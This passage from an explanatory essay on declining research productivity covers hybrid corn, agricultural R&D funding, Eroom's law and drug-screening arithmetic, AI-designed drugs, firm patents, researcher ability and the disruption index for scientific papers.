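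Rizzo and colleagues argue that trials exaggerate progress, because breeders selected old hybrids for the climate, soils and farming of their time and new ones for today's. But their division of the gains between seeds and farming is partly arbitrary. Modern hybrids tolerate crowding better, which is one reason farmers can plant them more densely. In the 70-year comparison of hybrids, the yearly gain was more than twice as large with heavy fertiliser as with none. Breeders may therefore deserve some of the credit that Rizzo and colleagues give to farmers.

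Nebraska's irrigated fields are also unusual because they already produce about 84 percent of the maximum yield the crop model estimates for them. Still, if weather caused even part of the recent growth in American yields, farm data make research look more productive than it was. This error would be in the opposite direction from the one Asterisk describes.

### Hybrid corn

The best-known study of how farmers adopt new seed is about hybrid corn, an invention that changed plant breeding. Early in the twentieth century, breeders began serious work on crossing genetically different lines of corn to produce offspring more vigorous than either parent. Hybrid seed began to sell on a substantial scale in the early 1930s. It yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the older open-pollinated corn, whose plants fertilise one another freely in the field. That gain equals about a decade of yield growth at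 1.5 percent a year.

The economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn in *Hybrid Corn* (1957) and summarised the work in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). No single hybrid suited the whole United States, because corn has to match the length of the local growing season and resist local pests and diseases. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area, so Griliches (1960) called hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating". Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948.

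Once good hybrid corn seed was available, adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it neared its limit. Almost no farmers planted only hybrids the first time they tried them. Farmers switched fastest where hybrids raised profits the most. By 1959, hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt.

Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, saw the same pattern in the Green Revolution, the spread of modern crop varieties through developing countries. Breeders had to turn the general method into many specific varieties.

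A new method of this kind raises α, the scale constant in the equation for research productivity, so every later researcher gets more done. It can offset diminishing returns for a while, but β still applies to each further gain. Many plant scientists expected biotechnology to provide another such boost. Rizzo and colleagues cite predictions that it would raise the maximum yield of corn by 2 to 3.6 percent a year, many times the rate they found in Nebraska. Alston and Pardey are more positive, and credit gene editing, DNA-guided breeding and faster computers with keeping breeders productive. Both views can be right if the decline would have been steeper without these tools.

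Crop research has also remained very profitable for society. Moser (2021), in *Introduction*, cites Griliches's estimate that research into hybrid corn returned around 40 percent a year. Alston and Pardey point to a review of 492 studies which found that returns on agricultural research are as high as ever. Returns can stay high while research productivity falls because a 1 percent gain adds twice as many bushels on a field that yields twice as much, so it can justify more spending on research.

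### Public research spending since 2002

The crop data that Bloom and colleagues used end in 2009, when government support for American farm research was already falling. SAN's *The hidden cost of dwindling agricultural research* reports that public funding was 32 percent lower in 2023 than at its peak in 2002, a drop of about $4.7 billion. Some of the remaining money has moved to other goals, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity*.

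Lower government spending on research makes any recent slowdown in farm productivity growth harder to interpret, because each researcher may be achieving as much as before. Much of the effect of these cuts may also be still to come, since research takes a long time to reach farms. DTN's *An Urban's Rural View* (2026) reports a warning from the economists Philip Pardey and Vincent Smith that US agricultural productivity could start to fall unless public funding rises substantially and immediately.

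Most research on this question uses total factor productivity instead of yields. A bigger harvest that comes only from using more fertiliser raises this measure less than it raises yields.

Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines*, estimated how fast research investment would have to grow to keep American farm productivity from falling. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, they found that it would have to grow by 5 to 8 percent a year through 2050. At those rates, the budget would be 3.4 to 6.8 times as large after 25 years. Between 2002 and 2023, public funding fell by almost 2 percent a year.

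Growth in agricultural research spending has slowed in other countries too. Worldwide spending on food and farm research grew by 2.7 percent a year after inflation between 1980 and 2015, but by only 1.9 percent a year between 2015 and 2021, according to the Crawford Fund's *Global agrifood R&D slowdown and the case for doubling investment*. Agri-Pulse's *Economists ring alarm bells on ag R&D landscape* cites Pardey's finding that growth has slowed in over 60 percent of the world's economies in recent decades, and that almost a third of those are now cutting their spending.

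## Medicine, from new drugs to years of life saved

Economists measure progress in medicine either by counting new drugs or by estimating how many years of life research has saved. Research productivity fell on both measures in the late twentieth century, although productivity measured by new drugs stopped falling around 2010.

Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year. They measured research effort as the spending that drug companies reported to their American trade association, divided by the wage of skilled workers. Effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity, or approvals per unit of effort, fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, so the fall over the whole period was 5-fold. On average, productivity fell by 3.5 percent a year, halving every 20 years.

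This series measures progress by the number of drugs approved each year, because approvals had shown little trend for decades. The same research effort produced fewer drugs in absolute terms, so the result does not depend on percentage growth, which critics of the results for chips and corn consider too demanding a standard.

The count weights every drug equally, although only two or three of a typical year's new drugs succeed commercially. The spending figures also omit research that foreign companies do outside the United States.

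### Eroom's law and its causes

The drug industry calls this decline Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, coined the term with colleagues in 2012. They found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. In the series by Bloom and colleagues, research productivity halved about every 11 years up to 2007. Part of the difference is probably because Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages, which rose faster than prices.

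The tools of drug discovery improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Yet drugs in human trials were more likely to fail in the 2010s than in the 1970s, and failures account for most of the cost of a successful drug.

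Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. Scannell said in an interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that these causes still broadly explain the period up to 2010.

One is competition from older drugs, which he calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Just as a new band would struggle if everyone already had the Beatles' records for almost nothing, a new cholesterol drug has to compete with cheap generics that doctors are happy to prescribe. Companies therefore move on to harder diseases. Scannell and Bosley point out that old drugs make undiscovered ones less valuable without making them harder to find, so a company would have little worth selling even if it could repeat the discoveries of the 1980s as easily as before.

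Regulation has also become stricter. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and companies have since had to prove that a drug works before selling it. Regulators added more requirements after later scandals and rarely loosened them. But approvals per dollar had been falling since 1950, so regulation can't be the whole cause. Scannell told Lubroth that he would now put less blame on the regulator, which probably reflects what society expects. Some of the extra cost pays for better evidence and safer trials, which a count of new drugs doesn't measure.

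Drug companies also got used to responding to problems by adding people and money, because drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000. A big budget was a mark of status. Returns have since fallen, and Scannell thinks this habit has probably weakened. The timing roughly fits with the decline ending in 2010.

The remaining cause is that companies expected too much from molecular biology and fast screening. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta blockers for angina, and Scannell recalls that compounds were tested on a piece of beating guinea pig heart. In the early 1970s Black's team worked on drugs to reduce stomach acid, partly by testing them in live animals. A single experiment could show them a compound's strength, its side effects and how the body handled it. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds,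 but the researchers learned a lot from it.

By the 1990s, the standard method was to pick a single protein that seemed to drive a disease and screen large collections of molecules for the ones that bound to it most tightly. This was much faster, but in the early days it often produced potent compounds with serious faults that researchers discovered only in more realistic tests. Researchers also can't use this method to find drugs like metformin, a common diabetes medicine with no clear single target.

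A more familiar explanation is that researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Scannell and Bosley are wary of it, partly because it may underrate how hard the earlier discoveries were. It is also circular when the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has become less productive.

### How a slightly worse model cancels faster screening

Companies can't try thousands of molecules on people, so they test them first in models such as cell cultures and mice. Scannell and Bosley use the term *predictive validity* for how closely a model's ranking of drug candidates matches their ranking in people. They express it as a correlation, where 1 means the model ranks candidates perfectly and 0 means it does no better than chance.

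A simplified calculation shows why small changes in this correlation matter so much. Suppose a company screens 1,000 molecules and takes the highest-scoring one forward. If scores follow a bell curve, that molecule typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, it will on average be half as far above the average in people, or 1.6 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.4, it will on average be only 1.3 standard deviations above.

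To get back to 1.6, the company needs a molecule that scores about 4.05 in the laboratory, which means screening about 23,000 molecules. The 0.1 drop in correlation cancels the benefit of screening 23 times as many. If the correlation fell to 0.3, the company would have to screen roughly 18 million.

Scannell and Bosley's full model calculates the share of chosen candidates that would succeed. When good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates screened. If the correlation is very low, screening more candidates barely helps.

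Adding more tests doesn't make up for weak ones either. In one of their examples, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes only the top tenth. Finding one good drug takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests in a row at 0.7 each, and 70 with three at 0.6 each. The single strong test also lets through a smaller proportion of bad drugs.

The calculation shows that slightly worse models could explain Eroom's law, but Scannell and Bosley offer only a hypothesis about why models would have got worse. A model that predicts human results well soon leads to good treatments. There is then less reason to keep working on that disease, so researchers move to diseases with poorer models. The good models are a kind of low-hanging fruit that can be defined without looking at research costs.

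Plenty of evidence suggests that current animal and cell models are poor, though none of it establishes that models were better in 1960. Scannell told Lubroth that around 90 percent of projects fail in people, though presumably the drugs worked in the animals and cells that researchers tried first. The 2023 review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over into randomised human trials. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carry over to patients.

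Companies also have weak incentives to improve their models. Scannell described cancer researchers who knew their models were poor but saw little point in paying for better ones. Once early trial results reveal which protein a drug acts on, competitors can develop their own drugs against that protein without having paid for the model. Academics gain little from spending years checking whether a disease in mice resembles the human one.

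The usual way of valuing a drug adds to the problem, because it gives each stage of testing a fixed chance of success and treats the stages as independent. Suppose 10 percent of candidates are good, and an early trial passes 80 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones. It passes 44 percent overall, and 18 percent of those are good. A better trial that passes only 20 percent of the bad ones passes 26 percent overall, and 31 percent of those are good. If the company leaves its estimate for the next stage unchanged, the better trial only lowers the drug's calculated chance of success. Scannell and John Mellnik proposed in 2025 that companies track good and bad candidates separately, so that they can estimate the financial value of better decisions.

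### Years of life saved

Counting years of life avoids treating a minor drug like a major one, and it also captures progress in surgery and other care. Bloom and colleagues calculated each disease's contribution as follows:

years of life saved = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

If a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each death shortens a life by 12 years, and its death rate falls by 2 percent, the gain is 0.06 years of life per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. The estimate for cancer in the 2000s was about the same, down from more than 100 around 1990.

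Counting years gained suits life expectancy because it tends to rise in a straight line. Americans have gained about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The highest female life expectancy of any country has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Measured as percentage growth, this steady progress would look like a slowdown.

Research spending on a single disease is hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of papers about the disease in PubMed, a database of medical publications. They then repeated the calculation using only papers on clinical trials.

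| Disease | Rise in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Rise in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

For cancer as a whole, the trend in research productivity depends heavily on how effort is measured. Years of life saved per publication hardly changed in three decades, while years saved per trial fell almost 5-fold.

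Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then began to fall, but the totals don't show the earlier rise. Years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than 8 for each published cancer trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find before they get harder to find.

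The measure of cancer deaths, the proportion of patients who die within five years of diagnosis, may be part of the reason. When doctors find tumours earlier, more patients survive for five years after diagnosis, even if none of them live any longer. Mammograms spread quickly in the United States during the 1980s, which would have made progress against breast cancer look faster until most women were having regular mammograms.

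For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues used the death rate among everyone aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from people never developing the disease. That rate also falls when people stop smoking, which has little to do with how many heart trials researchers published that year.

Publications are an unusual measure of effort, since most studies of science treat them as output. There is some support for using them this way, because the economist Frank Lichtenberg found that the amount of published research on a type of cancer correlates with later mortality and years of life saved. But scientists can split the same work into more papers, and databases can get better at labelling trials, either of which would make effort seem to grow faster than it did. If trials grew larger, counting them would understate the growth in effort. The steep declines per trial therefore deserve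 less confidence than the drug figures, which are based on spending.

### Drug approvals since 2010

Ringel, Scannell and colleagues revisited the trend with another decade of data in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). In *Journal Club* (2020), a discussion of that work on an investment firm's website, Pande, Richardson and Conde identified 2010 as the apparent turning point, which was also the last year in Scannell's original data.

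The improvement has lasted but has not grown much. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. Bloom and colleagues show a stronger recovery, with research productivity about doubling between 2007 and 2014, but they were comparing the lowest point in their series with one of the best years for approvals.

The FDA approved about 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* lists 50 approvals in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. The 46 approvals in 2025 were close to the average for the previous few years and above the average of 38 since 2007, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found that the number of first-in-class drugs also held steady.

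Approvals have picked up in 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 new drugs approved by 11 September. Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, counted 46 by mid-October and judged that half work in a new way. At that pace, the year's total would be close to the record of 59, set in 2018.

This happened even though many staff left the FDA in 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the staff shortage is affecting drug companies. The shortage had not visibly reduced approvals by the autumn, and Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, called the third quarter the agency's busiest of the year so far. A good year for approvals is also weak evidence about current research, because most new drugs began as projects many years earlier.

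If approvals have nearly doubled since the 2000s while approvals per dollar stayed flat after 2010, then inflation-adjusted spending must have grown about as fast as approvals. Companies are getting more drugs mainly by spending more on research. It is less clear whether they will keep doing so, since Scannell thinks returns on drug research have recently been below the cost of capital. The GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity may have raised returns slightly in the last year or two.

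The count is also a poor measure of how much each drug helps. Within three weeks in August and September 2026, the FDA approved daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer, zilganersen for the rare brain disorder Alexander disease, and a tracer that helps doctors read brain scans, and each counted as one new drug. According to Hume, daraxonrasib doubled typical survival among previously treated patients. If companies have shifted towards rare diseases, where there are fewer older drugs to beat, approvals could rise without research getting any better at finding treatments for common diseases.

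The usual count also makes recent progress look smaller because it leaves out vaccines and cell and gene therapies, which a separate part of the FDA approves. Including that part's products brings the 2025 total to 58.

### AI-designed drugs

AI has so far shortened the early stages of drug development the most, when researchers choose a target and design a molecule. Insilico Medicine used AI for both steps in developing rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company reported going from the search for a target to a molecule ready for the safety studies that precede human trials in about 18 months.

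Testing the drug in people took longer. The first human trials began around the start of 2022, and Nature Medicine published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but it takes a larger and longer trial to show that a drug like this works.

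Scannell's worry about AI follows from his work on predictive validity. Some companies choose a biological model because it is easy to automate, and use AI to test far more molecules in it. If the model is poor, he told Lubroth, this "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He also thinks a shortage of good biological data often limits these systems more than their algorithms do, and new data can be slow to collect.

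The same arithmetic is a reason for optimism if AI improves the models themselves, since raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 in the earlier example helped as much as screening 23 times as many molecules. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start from human data or work on predicting toxicity, and about using AI to get more out of realistic laboratory tests. These are his expectations rather than trial results, and he runs a biotech company and advises several others in the field.

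Faster discovery could also increase duplication. High prices for cancer drugs have already drawn many companies towards a limited set of targets, and Scannell suspects this has raised the failure rate. If AI makes candidates cheap to design, more companies may crowd into the same areas and compete for the same trial patients.

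## The US economy and its firms: are ideas harder to find, or growth?

Research productivity has also fallen in the US economy as a whole, so new fields have not made up for the declines in chips, crops and medicine. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 13 years.

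Most of this fall comes from rising effort. Research effort grew 23-fold, which would have cut research productivity 23-fold even if total factor productivity (TFP) had kept growing at its 1930s rate. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell 1.7-fold, entirely because effort rose. An explanation therefore has to cover why so much extra research never sped up growth, as well as why growth has been slow since 2000.

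The measure of research effort includes spending on software, books, music and films. Films do little for productivity, and there was no software industry in the 1930s, so the series may exaggerate the growth of research. Even if effort had risen only a quarter as much, about 6-fold, research productivity would still have fallen about 10-fold.

Other rich countries show a similar pattern. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, combined data from 18 rich countries, including the United States. The number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while TFP growth stayed at around 1 percent a year until 2000 and then dropped. TFP growth per researcher fell to less than half its 1980 level.

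### Listed firms

Bloom and colleagues also calculated research productivity for individual companies on the US stock market. It fell in more than 85 percent of them, by an average of about 10 percent a year in the 2017 version of the study. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) gives the range in the published version as 8 to 10 percent. At those rates, research productivity halves every seven to nine years.

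The evidence from firms is weaker than the case studies, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. A firm's sales are a poor guide to how many ideas it has found. A firm can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the economy's stock of ideas. Many firms also join the stock market after a burst of rapid growth and slow down as they mature, however good their research is.

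### Do research dollars still produce patents?

All these calculations infer ideas from growth, which works only if a given increase in ideas always produces the same increase in output. If regulation or weaker competition slowed the economy, the method would show a fall in research productivity even though researchers were finding as many new ideas as before.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to measure ideas, and examines separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still produce growth. The researchers matched US patents to confidential Census records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the same puzzle as the national figures. Research spending roughly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

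Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose about 1.5-fold between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Economists in the 1990s had built models to explain the opposite trend, a fall in patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues also find a fall among listed companies, whose research spending grew more than fourfold. But those companies' share of American patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent. The share held by manufacturers, the other group such studies usually examine, fell from over 70 percent to 30 percent.

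Because many patents are trivial, Fort and colleagues also used two measures of quality. One counts citations from other companies' patents within five years. The other counts breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar over the whole period. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, then fell back. That fits the idea that discoveries within a field become scarcer until somebody opens a new field.

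The rise in patents per dollar is less of a challenge to diminishing returns than the paper's title suggests. Research spending in these data rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar 1.5-fold, so patents per year rose roughly 4.4-fold. If the stock of patents grew about as much, Romer's model implies that patents per dollar should also have risen 4.4-fold. Dividing the growth of effort by the growth of ideas gives

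β = ln 2.9 / ln 4.4 ≈ 0.7

This is far below Bloom and colleagues' figure of just over 3 for the whole economy, but it still means diminishing returns.

The answer changes if each patent improves its field by a fixed percentage, as an idea does in Bloom and colleagues' definition. Then more patents per dollar means higher research productivity, and β is below zero. Patent counts can't show which assumption is right. In their test of growth, Fort and colleagues use the percentage increase in a firm's stock of patents, which fits the first assumption better.

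### How patents respond to spending

Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm with twice its usual accumulated research spending obtained about 20 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s, it obtained about 39 percent more. The elasticity of patents with respect to research spending therefore rose from 0.26 to 0.48. When they measured effort by payroll, this elasticity was generally flat or rising, whether they counted payroll in research laboratories, professional and management offices or the whole firm.

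These are correlations, and a firm that finds a promising technology may increase both its budget and its patenting. But this could explain the upward trend only if the effect had grown stronger over time, which would be odd if ideas were running out.

The elasticity resembles λ, the duplication parameter, within a single firm. It measures how much more a firm gets by spending more at a given time, not whether its field has become harder. If returns to accumulated knowledge are diminishing, there should be a downward trend common to all firms after accounting for their spending.

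Fort and colleagues estimated that trend in 18 ways, using different measures of patents and effort, and found a statistically significant long-run decline in only two. But one of them is the most direct comparison, between the number of patents and research spending. There, patents grew much more slowly than the rise in spending alone would predict.

Both the declines and the flat trends are hard to interpret because the common trend depends on the elasticity. In the equation, the trend is the number of patents expected from a firm with one unit of research. Suppose a firm has 1,000 units and obtains the same number of patents in both periods. When the elasticity rises from 0.26 to 0.48, the research term in the equation becomes 4.6 times as large, so the common trend has to fall by the same factor to keep the number of patents unchanged. The decline in the most direct comparison may therefore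 be partly due to the rising elasticity.

### From patents to growth

In their last test, Fort and colleagues examined whether firms that add patents still grow faster. They compared five-year growth in sales per worker with growth in each firm's stock of patents. The relationship was positive in most periods and strongest in the later years. The growth left over after accounting for patents weakened, especially after 2002. They conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find.

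This result seems to have changed between drafts. Ando and colleagues cite a 2025 version as suggesting that patents translate into growth less effectively than they once did.

A firm's own growth also leaves out much of the value of its ideas, because other people can use them too. Suppose a patent in 1980 added $1 million to its owner's output and $3 million to that of other firms, and a similar patent today adds $1 million to its owner's output and $1 million to that of other firms. The test would show no change, because the owner gains as much as before. But the economy gets half as much from each patent. Fort and colleagues raise this possibility, because lower spillovers between firms would show up in the unexplained part of growth. Bloom and colleagues would count the same change as a fall in research productivity.

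Patent data also leave out ideas that companies keep as trade secrets. If those ideas matter more for growth and have become scarcer, the data would not show the decline. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence that patents have not simply become worse, but the link may also exist because successful firms have more money to spend on lawyers and patent applications.

### Rising returns and faster obsolescence

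Ando and colleagues measure research by how much it adds to a manufacturer's revenue, not by patents, after accounting for the firm's labour, equipment and materials. Using Census data from 1976 to 2018, they found that the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of accumulated research (the marginal return) has doubled since the 1970s.

They began by questioning the earlier firm results. If research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, they reasoned, managers should have noticed and cut research budgets, but American companies kept increasing them. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, since a growing market can justify paying more for each improvement, as it did for chips.

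High returns are also a puzzle, because firms should keep adding research until the last dollar only just pays for itself. In the standard model, this happens when

marginal return = price of research × (interest rate + rate of obsolescence)

Obsolescence is the share of a firm's research that loses its commercial value each year. If the price of research is 1, the interest rate is 5 percent and obsolescence is 10 percent, research has to return 15 percent to cover both. If the return doubles to 30 percent while the interest rate falls to 2 percent, obsolescence must have risen to 28 percent. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research did fall, so Ando and colleagues conclude that obsolescence rose substantially.

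The likely cause is competition. Visicalc, which Ando and colleagues describe as the first personal computer spreadsheet, appeared in 1979 and soon faced more than 18 rivals. Lotus introduced a better product in 1983 and took over the market. The researchers found that firms reduce their own research when rivals do more, and that this effect has strengthened sharply since 1990. They used this effect to estimate a minimum rate of obsolescence, which also rose sharply.

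Faster obsolescence could explain how research became more rewarding for individual firms without speeding up the economy, since part of one company's gain is another's loss. But when a better spreadsheet replaces an older one, users keep the improvement, and it should still count towards national TFP. Faster obsolescence thus explains why firm-level returns are a poor guide to the economy's research productivity, but it doesn't show that the economy-wide decline isn't real.

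The evidence is also based on revenue rather than physical output, so a company that used research to gain market power and raise prices would appear to have become more productive.

### Less able researchers

Research may also have become less productive because researchers are, on average, less able than they used to be. About a tenth of American workers had a college degree in 1960, and more than a third did by 2017. If the most able people were already going to college and into research, those who joined them later must have had less aptitude for research.

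Ekerdt and Wu, in a paper forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. They define ability as the amount of research a person can do, and infer it from pay.

Two patterns in earnings drive the estimate. First, pay became much more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as it would if the range of ability had widened. Second, people who changed jobs differed in earlier pay from those who stayed. People who left research between 2010 and 2015 had earned 5.2 percent less than those who stayed, after adjusting for sex and ethnicity, while graduates who moved into research had earned 13.4 percent more than those who stayed in other work. The people who moved into or out of research were therefore less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate elsewhere.

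Nearly all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who went into research fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

Test scores and patent citations support the same conclusion. Ekerdt and Wu compared two national surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, and found that scientists and engineers in the later one had lower and more varied scores on a standard aptitude test. Other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. The later inventors may simply have needed more experience, because there was more to learn before they could contribute.

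The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. In the 2024 draft of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they attribute the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates to differences in ability. Top pay may have risen for other reasons, in which case ability fell by less. As a check, they compared their model with earlier research, which found that graduates' wage premium would have been around 30 percent higher in 2010 if their average ability hadn't declined since 1960. Their model gives 32 percent. In another version of the model, which starts in 1970 and treats immigrants separately, researchers' ability falls by 32 to 38 percent, depending on how immigrants' pay is explained.

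If researchers' average ability had halved by the 2000s, the same number of researchers would represent half as much effort as in the 1960s, and the 8-fold fall in research productivity between those decades would be closer to 4-fold. Dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage doesn't fully correct for this.

The 2024 draft lowers β from 1.7 to 0.9 by accounting for researchers' falling ability. The higher figure comes from dividing growth in the number of researchers, about 2.6 percent a year, by TFP growth of 1.5 percent. The difference matters for future growth because average ability stops falling once the research workforce stops expanding relative to the population. With population growth of 1 percent a year, long-run income growth would be 1.08 percent a year instead of 0.58 percent.

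### Do markets reward better firms less?

An economy also grows when customers and workers move to its more productive firms. Suppose two firms have equal workforces. One produces $100 an hour per worker, and the other has a better method and produces $120, so the average is $110. If a tenth of all the workers move to the more productive firm, the average rises 1.8 percent, to $112, without any new idea. If only a fortieth move, it rises less than 0.5 percent.

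According to the magazine Asterisk, researchers may be finding as many good ideas as before, but the firms that have them no longer expand as much. Fort and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They found that firms with more than 10,000 workers produced about 70 percent of breakthrough patents in the late 1970s, 59 percent in the 1990s and about 70 percent again by the 2010s. They suggest that new innovators may have grown large and then made it harder for others to enter.

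Their growth test can't settle the question because it measures sales per worker, or sales after accounting for changes in employment. If a firm used a better idea to hire thousands of people from less productive rivals, the test would not count that hiring as growth.

Weaker markets are a plausible reason for slow growth since the early 2000s, but they cannot easily explain the whole decline in research productivity since the 1930s. If each new idea now produced only half as much growth as it did then, correcting for that would reduce the 41-fold decline to about 20-fold. Weaker markets would explain the entire decline only if they had cut the growth from each idea to about a fortieth of its 1930s level.

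### Percentages or absolute gains

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, another short commentary on the original study, questions whether percentage growth should be the benchmark. The economist Thomas Philippon has proposed instead that growth is additive, meaning that productivity rises by about the same amount each year. Its percentage growth would then decline even if nothing had gone wrong with research.

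Whether growth is measured in percentage or absolute terms matters much less for the economy than for chips, because the economy has grown far more slowly. A β of just over 3 and a yearly fall of 5.1 percent in research productivity imply average TFP growth of about 1.6 percent a year. At that rate, TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. The absolute yearly gain in TFP rose about 1.8-fold while research effort rose 23-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 13-fold.

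Additive growth describes the path of productivity but doesn't explain why 23 times the effort produced less than twice the absolute gain. Absolute gains per researcher fall whenever β is above 1, so the yardstick objection is strongest if the true β is lower, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate. At their figure of 0.9, the absolute gain from a researcher of constant ability rises slightly each year.

Percentage growth also matters if each doubling of income improves people's lives by about the same amount, because steady improvement then requires income to grow by a steady percentage. The *Should-Read* commentary makes the related point that inventions add less to the wellbeing of people who are already rich.

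### What each view implies for β

The estimates below all set λ to 1.

| Interpretation | Implied β |
|---|---|
| The whole fall since the 1930s reflects harder ideas (Bloom and colleagues) | just over 3 |
| The same view, using the number of researchers since 1960 | 1.7 |
| Researchers have also become less able (Ekerdt and Wu) | 0.9 |
| The economy gets half as much growth from each idea as in the 1930s | 1.5 to 2 |
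| Each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock of ideas (data from Fort and colleagues) | about 0.7 |
| Each patent improves its field by a fixed percentage (same data) | below 0 |

The patent figures measure the growth of patents rather than of productivity, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Ando and colleagues' results don't give a β, because a firm's return includes sales taken from its rivals.

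Only the last interpretation in the table removes diminishing returns, and it holds only if a typical patent is still as large a percentage improvement as it was in the 1970s. A β of around 1 to 2 seems more plausible for the economy since 1960, given the evidence on researchers' ability. In that range, a 10-fold rise in the level of technology would cut research productivity by a factor of 10 to 100. At a β of 3, the factor would be 1,000.

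## University science: harder problems or worse institutions?

University science has no direct measure of progress. Its main product is published knowledge, so people usually study papers and the citations between them. In the best-known study, published in *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that both had become much less "disruptive" over the decades. The finding came up in congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials, according to *The Economist*.

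They define a disruptive paper as one that makes earlier work obsolete, and a consolidating paper as one that builds on it. Their example of disruption is James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which made rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix obsolete.

### The disruption index

Park, Leahey and Funk scored each paper with the disruption index, also called the CD index. It sorts papers from the following five years into three groups:

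- **F** is the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- **B** is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- **R** is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1, for a paper that everyone cites together with its sources, to 1, for a paper that everyone cites alone. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) gives an example in which three later papers cite only the paper, two cite it together with its references, and one cites only a reference. The paper's score is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2 + 1), or about 0.17. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham, which also led to a Nobel Prize but relied on existing theorems, scores −0.22.

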